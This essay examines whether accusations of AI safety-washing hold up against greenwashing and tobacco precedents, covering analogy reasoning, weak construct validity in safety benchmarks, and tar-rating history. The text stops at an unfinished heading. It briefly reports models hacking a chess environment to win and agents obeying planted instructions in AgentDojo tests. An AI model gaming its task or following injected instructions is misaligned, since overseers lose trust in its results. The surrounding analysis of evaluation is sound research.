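# Where comparisons with greenwashing and the tobacco industry fail for AI safety claims

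## What safety-washing is and how a comparison with tobacco or greenwashing can be tested

Safety-washing means presenting a company, product or piece of research as contributing more to AI safety than it does. The word is a variation on greenwashing, which means presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. Critics use it mostly about frontier AI, which here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI.

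Many AI companies publish a good deal about safety, often including a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Critics answer that cigarette and oil companies also published reassuring material. People who make this comparison usually also predict that the assurances will prove empty, that outsiders will have to show it, and that regulation will arrive decades late. Whether any of these predictions follows depends on how the industries differ. A disanalogy is a feature that one case has and the other lacks, and only some disanalogies defeat an argument.

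### Three complaints under one word

The short online essay *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed the word and began with an example from the oil industry. Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. By the account Scholl relied on, the company spends little on upkeep and many millions on television advertisements featuring the preserve. Scholl warned that this account comes from a book critical of Chevron, though he confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. He expected something similar in AI alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. As the field drew money and attention, more people would gain by dressing up their projects as alignment work. His example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A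 reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018, so Scholl may have done more to spread it than to coin it.

That complaint is about image, but other writers use "safety-washing" to mean an overstated commitment inside a company. For example, a developer might set up a safety team and promote it in interviews, but give it little say over what the company builds or when it releases it. Or the developer might choose whichever meaning of "safety" is easiest to satisfy, such as a chatbot that avoids offensive language, while its audience is worried about something much worse. Everything the developer says may be true and still give a misleading impression of how much weight safety carries in the company's decisions.

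Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought the term into research with *Safetywashing*. They worry that gains in capability can pass for gains in safety. They found that many safety benchmarks (standard tests with a score) largely track general capability, so a developer can train a larger model, get a better score on one of these benchmarks, and report progress on safety. Engineers can usually tell whether an ordinary computer system has become faster or more secure, but improvements in AI capability and safety are much harder to separate. Safetywashing can happen without anyone lying, because Ren and colleagues include work that people misconstrue as safety research, and researchers can misconstrue their own work.

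These complaints need different evidence, so an accusation that shifts between them is hard to prove or to answer. To test the complaint about Chevron's butterflies, a critic would compare the advertising budget with the maintenance budget. To prove that a safety team is only for show, they would want to know whether it has ever delayed a release, which outsiders can rarely find out. For a benchmark, they would check whether the score would have risen anyway as the model grew.

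Safety-washing differs from honest failure. Scholl's other example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. He guessed that the signs do the environment slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care, but he suspected that hotels would care less if water were cheaper. Whether a claim is washing therefore doesn't depend on whether its effect is good or bad. It depends on the gap between the claim and the contribution, judged by what the claimant could have known at the time. Suppose a developer tests a model for the ability to help build weapons, finds none, and releases it, and users later discover the ability. The developer failed honestly if it had explained what its tests could miss, but it safety-washed if it had presented them as proof of safety, and would have done so even if nobody had ever discovered the ability.

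Disagreement about priorities is not safety-washing either. A researcher who thinks human extinction from AI is far-fetched, and works on bias in medical diagnosis instead, can call that work AI safety in good faith. Someone who considers extinction the top priority may think the effort is misplaced, but the researcher has not misrepresented the work.

"AI washing" differs from safety-washing. Hodge (2026), in *Criminally Overhyped*, describes it as marketing in which companies exaggerate or invent their use of AI. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements of this kind (Fortune, 2024). Delphia had claimed to use AI to predict which companies were about to succeed. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began its own campaign against deceptive AI claims that September,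 and scrutiny has since intensified, according to Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) likens AI washing to greenwashing because both exploit technical claims that outsiders struggle to verify. The comparison is fair for customers, but a regulator with legal powers can ask to see the software and check whether a company such as Delphia used AI as it described. With a frontier AI company, the doubt is about whether the product is as safe, or the company as careful, as the company suggests, rather than whether the product contains AI, and inspecting the software does not settle that.

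### The two precedents

By the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1952 *Reader's Digest* publicized the findings to a mass readership in "Cancer by the carton". Demand for cigarettes fell. In December 1953 executives of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, according to *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). In 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The companies described people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and created a committee to fund research on tobacco and health. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla,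 2021), most of its grants went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and some went to studies that blamed lung cancer on other causes, including pet birds. One executive described the strategy as "Doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and a mild warning appeared on packets two years later. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for between $200 billion and $240 billion over the first 25 years.

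Oil companies advertised themselves as kind to nature and also cast doubt on the danger of climate change, and the comparison tends to treat these as one practice. Chevron's butterfly advertising is an example of the first, and it never mentions climate change. In 1968 a Stanford Research Institute report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In the 1970s and 1980s Exxon bought "advertorials", paid space made to read like opinion articles, in *The New York Times* and elsewhere. According to *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025), Exxon used them to present itself as a responsible steward of energy and to play down the evidence on climate. In its 1980 booklet *Two Energy Futures*, the Petroleum Institute promoted further growth in fossil fuels and, according to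 Bommasani and colleagues, misrepresented the views of the scientists it cited. Lawsuits over the deception followed, as they had for tobacco.

Companies that greenwash exaggerate their virtue, while companies that run doubt campaigns, as tobacco companies did, understate the danger of their products. The term "safety-washing" comes from greenwashing, but it probably gets most of its force as an accusation from the comparison with tobacco. A company can do either without the other, so evidence that an AI developer exaggerates how careful it is does not by itself show that it hides a hazard.

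### Who draws the comparison, and what for

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the tobacco companies with "Big Tech", a list of fourteen firms that includes Google, Microsoft, Huawei, Alibaba and OpenAI, and focus on the money these firms give to academic research on AI and its ethics. They are unusually open about their reasons for the comparison. They write that the tobacco literature shows a critic what to look for, and they also want to borrow the disgust that readers feel at tobacco money. When they presented early versions of the work, well-meaning academics insisted that peer review would protect research from its funders. Abdalla and Abdalla pointed out that medical researchers have peer review too and never regarded it as a cure for tobacco funding. Mentioning tobacco made people think harder about conflicts of interest, which is a respectable use of an analogy. But disgust at tobacco money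 is not evidence about AI companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla themselves call the analogy "polarizing and imperfect".

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, study the wider problem of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the bodies that oversee it towards its own interests. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to bribery, and two annotators checked each of 100 news articles for them, finding 249 instances. One mechanism is "ethics washing", which they define to include posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, so safety-washing is one tactic among many here. They match the tactics to those of tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical companies in order to recommend remedies that reformers urged or used against those industries, such as binding rules on contact between companies and officials, and public campaigning.

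The count is weaker evidence than it might seem. Birhane and colleagues drew the list of mechanisms partly from studies of the older industries, so some resemblance to tobacco was there from the start. Before the annotators discussed their choices and reached agreement, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues also don't claim that the mechanisms changed any regulation. The study is a useful catalogue of conduct reported by journalists, but it doesn't show whether the tactics work for AI companies as they worked for tobacco companies.

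Jones and Sunderland, who work at the US political reform group Issue One, use the history to argue for legislation. They write about technology companies in general, especially social media, and conclude that voluntary reform "is a fantasy".

The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, contains the most cautious version of the comparison. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and oil as case studies in what happens when companies hold evidence that the public lacks, and they argue from these cases for transparency and independent checks on what companies claim. They say they do not mean to suggest that AI development follows the same path or incentives, or that AI companies have the same motives as the companies in the case studies. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, and that only time will show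 whether the companies' conduct matches their declarations. The recommendation does not depend on AI executives resembling tobacco executives, because independent checks are worth having whether a company is dishonest, overconfident or simply mistaken.

Not all critics of the AI industry accept the comparison. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives are doing nearly the opposite of what tobacco executives did, because they advertise enormous future dangers and so draw attention away from present ones. Jones and Sunderland also distrust the industry, but they disagree with him about which strategy it is following.

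### How to test an argument from analogy

Philosophers have a standard form for such arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out as follows:

1. A source case *S* resembles a target case *T* in certain known respects.
2. *S* has a further feature *Q*.
3. So, plausibly, *T* has *Q* too, or some similar feature *Q\**.

Here *S* is tobacco or oil and *T* is frontier AI. The philosopher Mary Hesse arranged arguments of this kind in two columns, one for each case. Horizontal relations run across the columns. For example, cigarette companies paid for university research, and AI companies do too. Vertical relations connect features within one column. For example, paying for research helped cigarette companies delay regulation.

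Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences does not show how good an analogy is, because the similarities may be irrelevant to the conclusion. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody infers that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock. Many of the parallels between AI companies and tobacco companies could be irrelevant in the same way.

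In 1966, Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy between a source, the case we reason from, and a target, the case we reason about. The two cases must share observable similarities. Within the source, the shared features must have some tendency to cause the further feature that we infer in the target. And nobody must have shown that the source's essential properties or causal relations are missing from the target. For example, physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of flow.

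Her requirements are somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and points attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the attraction to points. The word "essential" is also a problem, since what is essential depends on what the analogy is for. A box differs from a rectangle in many ways, but the fact that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter is still a good reason to suspect that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

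Paul Bartha's 2010 account deals with this by starting from the vertical relations and setting two conditions. Under *prior association*, the person making the argument must spell out how the known similarities are connected with the further feature in the source. For the rectangle, this means going through the proof and listing the assumptions it uses. Under *potential for generalization*, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. This requires that there be no critical disanalogy, meaning that no feature the connection depends on in the source is known to lack a counterpart in the target.

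In a historical comparison, a shared feature supports a conclusion only if it helped produce that outcome in the earlier case. A difference matters only if the lesson depended on the missing feature. For example, cigarettes burn and software does not, but this doesn't affect lessons about research funding, because none of them depended on combustion. Nobody can therefore judge the tobacco comparison sound or unsound as a whole, because it combines separate arguments, each with its own premises and reasoning.

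Some analogies are meant to show that a conclusion is probable, and others only that an idea deserves investigation. Abdalla and Abdalla mostly use theirs for the second purpose, and they say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academia. What tobacco companies hid can be a reason to investigate the same areas in AI companies, despite many differences between the industries that would defeat an argument that AI companies are hiding things. When an argument from analogy fails, its conclusion loses that support but may still be true, so a critical disanalogy between cigarettes and AI would not show that any AI company is honest.

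### A worked example

Consider a hopeful argument: independent scientists exposed the tobacco industry, so independent scientists will expose AI companies if their safety claims are false.

Prior association concerns how scientists linked smoking to harm, which they did by comparing smokers with non-smokers. A 1954 American Cancer Society study found that the death rate was 52% higher among smokers than among non-smokers. Such studies need a large number of people who have already been harmed and a way to find out who used the product. Researchers could get both without a cigarette company's permission. Smokers could tell them how much they smoked, and any laboratory could buy a packet and test its contents. The industry could pay for rival studies and call for more research, but it could not stop researchers from getting the evidence.

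The catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so there are no victims to study, as there were patients in the case of tobacco. Harms already under way are easier to study but still hard to prove. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it is much easier to point to a person's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm is damaging democracy. Bommasani and colleagues observe that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of the effects of AI on society once it is in wide use. They raise this as a problem for regulation, but it is also a problem for epidemiology, because if everyone is exposed, researchers have no unexposed group to compare with, as they had with non-smokers.

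AI partly has the other ingredient, a product anyone can buy and test. Anybody can pay to use a leading chatbot, or download Meta's Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek's R1 and run it on their own machines. Outside testers have found troubling behaviour this way. When set to play chess, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 tried to win by hacking the game's environment. But a paying user cannot see the training data, the models a company keeps for internal use, or what millions of other users have done with the product. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, developers averaged 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the effects of their models after release. Data on those effects are AI's closest equivalent to patient records. Jones and Sunderland call control over such data an advantage that even the tobacco industry lacked.

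The tobacco precedent gives some reason to expect outsiders to catch false claims about how a released model behaves in a test they can repeat, but very little reason to expect them to catch false claims about unreleased models or disasters that have not yet happened.

Another difficulty is that the source's phrase "exposed the tobacco industry" covers two events. Scientists exposed the hazard, mostly in the 1950s. Lawsuits exposed the deceit decades later by forcing internal documents into the open, and Abdalla and Abdalla stress that historians can see the industry's intentions only because of that litigation. The deceit is what matters for an accusation of safety-washing, which concerns the gap between what a company claims and what it knows or does. For tobacco, lawyers, not scientists, established that gap. They acted for sick smokers and for states that wanted to recover their costs,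 so exposing the deceit also depended on there being victims.

A more pessimistic argument from the same history is that researchers who depend on an industry's money drift towards questions the industry likes. In the tobacco case, the people who controlled the grants, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous, and applicants who needed the money could see what to leave out. This required a funder with a stake in the answer and researchers short of other funds. It did not depend on patients or cigarettes, so the differences between tobacco and AI that weaken the hopeful argument do not affect this one. Whether it applies to AI depends on who pays for AI research and on what terms.

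## Emissions can be counted but AI safety has no agreed quantity

Accusations of greenwashing can often be checked against numbers. A campaigner who doubts an oil company's advertisements can look up how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the company emits and compare the figure with the impression the advertisements give. Tonnes emitted can be treated as an outcome measure, which measures the harm or benefit itself. The harm is the warming, but a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so tonnes are a good measure of that harm.

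AI developers mostly publish proxy measures, usually benchmark scores, which stand in for an outcome because they are easier to obtain. How useful a proxy is depends on its construct validity, meaning whether the test measures the quality it is named for. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about construct validity in 1955, focusing on qualities that nobody can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies the idea to AI and points out that a benchmark is unlike a ruler or a set of scales because the abstract quality behind the score has no definite metric.

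### Checking a green claim against tonnes

HSBC put up two posters about climate change in the UK. One said the bank aimed to provide up to $1 trillion to help clients move to net zero. The other said it was helping to plant 2 million trees, which would lock in 1.25 million tonnes of carbon over their lifetime. The ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, received 45 complaints. According to Vixio's *HSBC In Hot Water Over Greenwashing Claims*, HSBC's annual report put the emissions of the oil and gas customers it financed at around 65.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Over their lifetime, the trees would offset about a week of those emissions, or not quite four weeks if the poster meant carbon rather than carbon dioxide.

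In October 2022 the regulator concluded that the posters "omitted material information and were therefore misleading", Fortune (2022) reported. The law firm CMS wrote in *UK ad regulator issues harsh ruling on "misleading" environmental advertising* (2023) that nothing in the ruling suggested the statements on the posters were inaccurate. The tonnage mattered because it showed how large the omission was.

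A company can also mislead by choosing which true number to publish. If an oil company cuts its emissions per barrel by 10% and raises output by 20%, its total emissions rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), but it can still advertise cleaner barrels. S&P Global estimates that in the oil sands in 2025, emissions per barrel fell by 2%, to 59 kilograms, while production rose by 150,000 barrels a day and total emissions rose by 2%, to 89 million tonnes. The EU's first sustainability reporting standards, as reproduced by Better Regulation, required a company with only a per-unit target to disclose the total as well, even if the total was going to rise.

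*Target*, by the World Resources Institute, finds that per-unit emissions figures can be useful in policy, although people often dismiss them as lax or deceptive. Totals can also make a company look better than it is. A writer at Trellis described an electricity company whose total emissions had fallen for years because it was producing less, while its emissions per unit crept up. Both figures are therefore useful, and readers can often get them for large oil companies. Shell's downstream emissions fell from 1.55 billion tonnes in 2019 to 1.07 billion in 2025, according to The Chemical Engineer's *bp reports rise in downstream emissions; Shell continues decline*, and anyone can compare that with how much Shell sold.

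Environmental accounting is itself inexact. Supply-chain emissions figures rely partly on estimates of what suppliers and customers do, and several companies can count the same tonne. The value of a forest carbon offset depends on a guess about what would have happened to the forest without it. Biodiversity has no single unit, since a project can add habitat while losing species. Basic accounting rules are also unfinished. In April 2026, the organisation behind the main standard for corporate emissions, GHG Protocol (2026), was still working on how companies should track per-unit emissions over time and estimate past emissions for acquired assets with few or no records.

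So the difference from AI is partly one of degree. A critic who doubts a company's claims about wildlife is in much the same position as a critic of AI safety claims. In disputes about carbon, though, both sides accept the tonne as the unit and disagree about how many tonnes there are and who is responsible for them.

### Why nobody can add up AI safety

Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. For an AI model, the likelihood depends on how many people use it, how many of them want to misuse it, and what tools and safeguards surround it. The harm could range from an insult to a weapon capable of mass killing. A refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, measures only the model's responses to one set of prompts, not how often real users make such requests or what they could do with the answers.

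Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks with the engineers' definition in mind. They found that 79% mainly or only counted passes and failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels. About 81% tested for risks researchers already understood, using predetermined prompts, and 68% looked at single exchanges rather than conversations. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but the gaps are too large for coding errors to explain. They also note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

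Yu and colleagues show what it would take to convert a benchmark score into an estimate of harm. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in one benchmark. They multiplied this failure rate by the share of queries likely to be of the relevant kind (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2%), the yearly queries on a medium-sized platform (3.6 million) and typical damages ($31,591). The result is roughly $10,000 a year. Assuming higher damages or a larger platform makes it a hundred to a thousand times bigger. Copyright is an easy case because courts set damages for infringement. There is no established dollar figure for the harm from helping someone with a pathogen, and no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how often one will happen.

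The barrel example has a counterpart in AI safety. Suppose a model receives a billion queries a month and violates its developer's safety rules in 1 of every 1,000, which makes a million violations. The developer then reduces the rate to 1 in 5,000 while use grows tenfold, so the model now commits 2 million violations a month. The developer can truthfully announce an 80% fall in the violation rate although the number of violations has doubled. An outsider can't discover the doubling without knowing the number of queries. Even then, the total is a worse measure than tonnes of emissions, because it counts a rude joke and a working recipe for nerve gas as one violation each.

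Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Google's gemini-3.6-flash had a lower failure rate, 9.7%, but about seven times the burden of the Anthropic model. These estimates are rough because they depend on assumptions about each platform's share of users and on grades from an AI model, which agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of the 30 items checked. A parent choosing a chatbot would still want to know the failure rate, while a public health official would care more about the total burden. A developer could reduce that total by losing users, without improving its model's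 replies.

### When a safety score measures capability

Without an agreed total, developers and researchers rely on benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tested how far these track capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To calculate the scores, they put the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most between models. Each model's capability score is its value on this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.

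They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between this ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

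| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising AI when human oversight is limited | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Freedom from stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
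| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The exceptions included several tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks. Scores with large negative correlations also track capability, but training a bigger model makes them worse, so they are hard to use for safetywashing.

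One of the examples can be worked out on paper. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model reports confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, the score is the average of

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The other part shrinks as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.24 is about four times worse. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that uses only the first part had a 20.1% correlation.

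Google DeepMind has reported a score that correlates strongly with capability as a safety result. The score came from BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and others include enough information to settle the answer. Google DeepMind reported its performance on the settled questions, which were included for comparison with the ambiguous ones and have a 76.8% correlation with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy still correlates more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. For example, one BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy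 is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

A high correlation with general capability undermines the suggestion that the developer did something for safety beyond building a more capable model. Even so, a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whatever the cause, and its users benefit. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say.

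The numbers also depend on the scoring rule and on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model labelled safe correlated at only 0.16, though the correlation had been 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models. The benchmark's headline score is worse still, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models.

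### Safety tests that disagree with one another

If these tests all measured a single quantity called safety, even imperfectly, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 recent models through four agent-safety benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no better than chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks for its user. On AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent works with, the attacks succeeded against both models every time. xAI's Grok 4.20 did worst on AgentHarm and best on AgentDojo.

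This doesn't make any of the four a bad test. Refusing to help a criminal and ignoring a planted instruction are different skills, and a model can have one without the other. A developer that reports only one as its safety score therefore tells the public very little about the other.

Benchmarks can also give different results for the same behaviour, which is more troubling. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected replies from 13 open models to the prompts of five benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies, then scored the same replies with every benchmark's method. The ForbiddenQuestions method rated about 97% of the replies to its own prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench method, which looks for specific harmful details, rated 12% of them unsafe. Agreement about which models were safer was good for fraud (a correlation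 of 0.84) but poor for privacy (0.29), where people disagree more about what counts as harm.

Even a single benchmark may measure more than one thing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the results of 81 AI models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A statistical model with one underlying tendency to refuse was clearly worse at predicting missing answers than a model with several such traits. The two should have done about equally well if one tendency explained the results. Three similar datasets were no use for this comparison because the average pass rate on each was between 92% and 94%, and the AI models' results barely differed.

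Desai and colleagues found the same contrast on a larger scale. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models consistently, while tests that shared a safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often agreed weakly or not at all. The researchers suggest that these safety concepts may each cover several qualities. That seems right, and it makes an agreed total less likely, because even better tests would still measure several qualities.

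### Claims that need no total

Many safety claims are narrower than "our model is safe", and outsiders can check some of them. If a developer says that a particular version of a model refused 98% of a published set of prompts, anyone with access to that version can repeat the test, provided the developer also publishes the scoring method. A good result may still mean only that the developer prepared the model for the test. Large differences between models are easier to trust than small ones. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the prompts and the scoring, Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models with their safeguards removed stayed among the four least safe. The order in the middle shifted, with one model moving nine places out of 13.

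Outsiders can also check a count of one well-defined event, if the developer discloses how much people use the product. With access to the right records, they can check claims about conduct, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release, without having to measure safety. Nobody can currently verify that a company has the safest models overall or that its work has made the world safer on balance, and critics can't verify the opposite either.

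The HSBC case suggests another kind of check, because the regulator objected to an omission rather than a false number. A developer that advertised its result on AgentHarm but left out its result on AgentDojo would be open to the same objection. A regulator would find this omission harder to judge, though. The carbon stored by HSBC's trees and the emissions from its customers' oil were both measured in tonnes, so anyone could see that the omitted figure was much larger than the advertised one. Two benchmark scores have no common unit, so someone would have to argue about which matters more.

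## Cigarette tar ratings, vehicle emissions tests and AI safety evaluations

Official tests of cigarettes and cars misled the public for decades, even though they reported results in agreed units, milligrams for tar and grams per kilometre for exhaust gas. The tests had poor construct validity because they did not measure what smokers inhaled or what cars emitted on the road. They are the obvious precedents for the suspicion that AI models do well in safety evaluations and worse outside them.

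### The smoking machine

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told cigarette companies that they could publish tar and nicotine figures obtained by a standard test, the Cambridge Filter Method. A machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length, and a laboratory weighs the tar. Tobacco industry researchers had picked these puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (Monograph 13, 2001). As the FTC later explained in the Federal Register (2008), it wanted the test to let smokers compare brands, not to imitate a person smoking, and most health officials in 1966 thought that less tar would mean less lung cancer.

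The sales-weighted average for tar by this method fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. The main innovation behind low-tar brands was a ring of tiny holes in the filter. When the machine puffs, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. Across 32 American brands, the share of air in a puff ranged from 0% to 83%.

Smokers want nicotine, so they compensate. If air makes up a fraction *d* of each puff, a smoker who wants as much smoke as in an undiluted puff of volume *V* has to take a puff of

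*V* / (1 − *d*).

Smokers can make up for the 23% air in a Marlboro Lights puff by enlarging it from 35 to 45 millilitres. For Carlton 100s, with 83% air, they would need a 206-millilitre puff, which is impractical. But they can also puff more often, or cover the ventilation holes with their lips or fingers. Most do not know the holes are there. When researchers taped over all the holes on a 4-milligram cigarette, the machine's tar reading rose from 4.4 to 12.6 milligrams. Across 32 studies, people took puffs averaging 43 millilitres about every 34 seconds, drawing roughly twice as much smoke per minute as the machine.

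The manufacturers expected this. They had found that smokers abandoned brands that actually delivered less nicotine, so they developed cigarettes that gave low readings on the machine but a full dose to smokers. The ratio of tar to nicotine is fairly fixed, so smokers who maintained their nicotine intake also took in as much tar as before. A 1975 company memo recorded that smokers received the same amounts of tar and nicotine from Marlboro Lights as from Marlboro.

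The National Cancer Institute concluded that smokers who chose to switch to lower-tar brands appeared to compensate completely for the lost nicotine, and that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no evident benefit to public health. Some studies found less lung cancer among smokers of low-tar brands, but people who choose these brands may worry more about their health and be more likely to quit, which would produce the same pattern. Smokers' lung cancer risk rose between two large American Cancer Society studies more than 20 years apart, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had smoked, although the tar ratings of their cigarettes had fallen sharply.

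### Barclay and the end of the official test

Brown & Williamson launched Barclay nationally in January 1981 as a 1-milligram cigarette, and within six months it had more than 1% of the American market. Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris were the first to complain about the tar rating. They told the FTC that a smoker's lips inevitably obstructed the air channels in Barclay's unusual filter. Three outside consultants reviewed the evidence separately and put the true rating between 3 and 7 milligrams. When the FTC stopped accepting the official figure, Brown & Williamson kept "1 mg" in its advertisements and changed the small print from "the FTC method" to "a recognized method".

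In *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that the tar claim for Barclay cigarettes was deceptive "although literally true". Smokers used tar ratings to compare brands, and Barclay delivered more tar than other cigarettes with the same rating. The court also found the ban on Barclay's tar claims too broad and sent it back for narrowing.

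Barclay's rivals had the laboratories and the motive to catch it, and AI developers could likewise test one another's released models. But Reynolds and Philip Morris also sold ventilated cigarettes, and they challenged Barclay's place in the ratings without challenging the rating system. Competitors can help catch a company that beats them unfairly on a bad test, but they have much less reason to expose the test itself when it makes all their products look better than they are.

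In 1997 the FTC proposed changes to the method. Cigarette companies argued for keeping it, and public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008, over the objections of the four largest American manufacturers. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby", in which each company would measure tar in its own way. The warning was self-serving but reasonable. AI developers are now in much the same position as companies in a tar derby, since they largely choose their own safety tests.

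### The Dutch challenge to the European test

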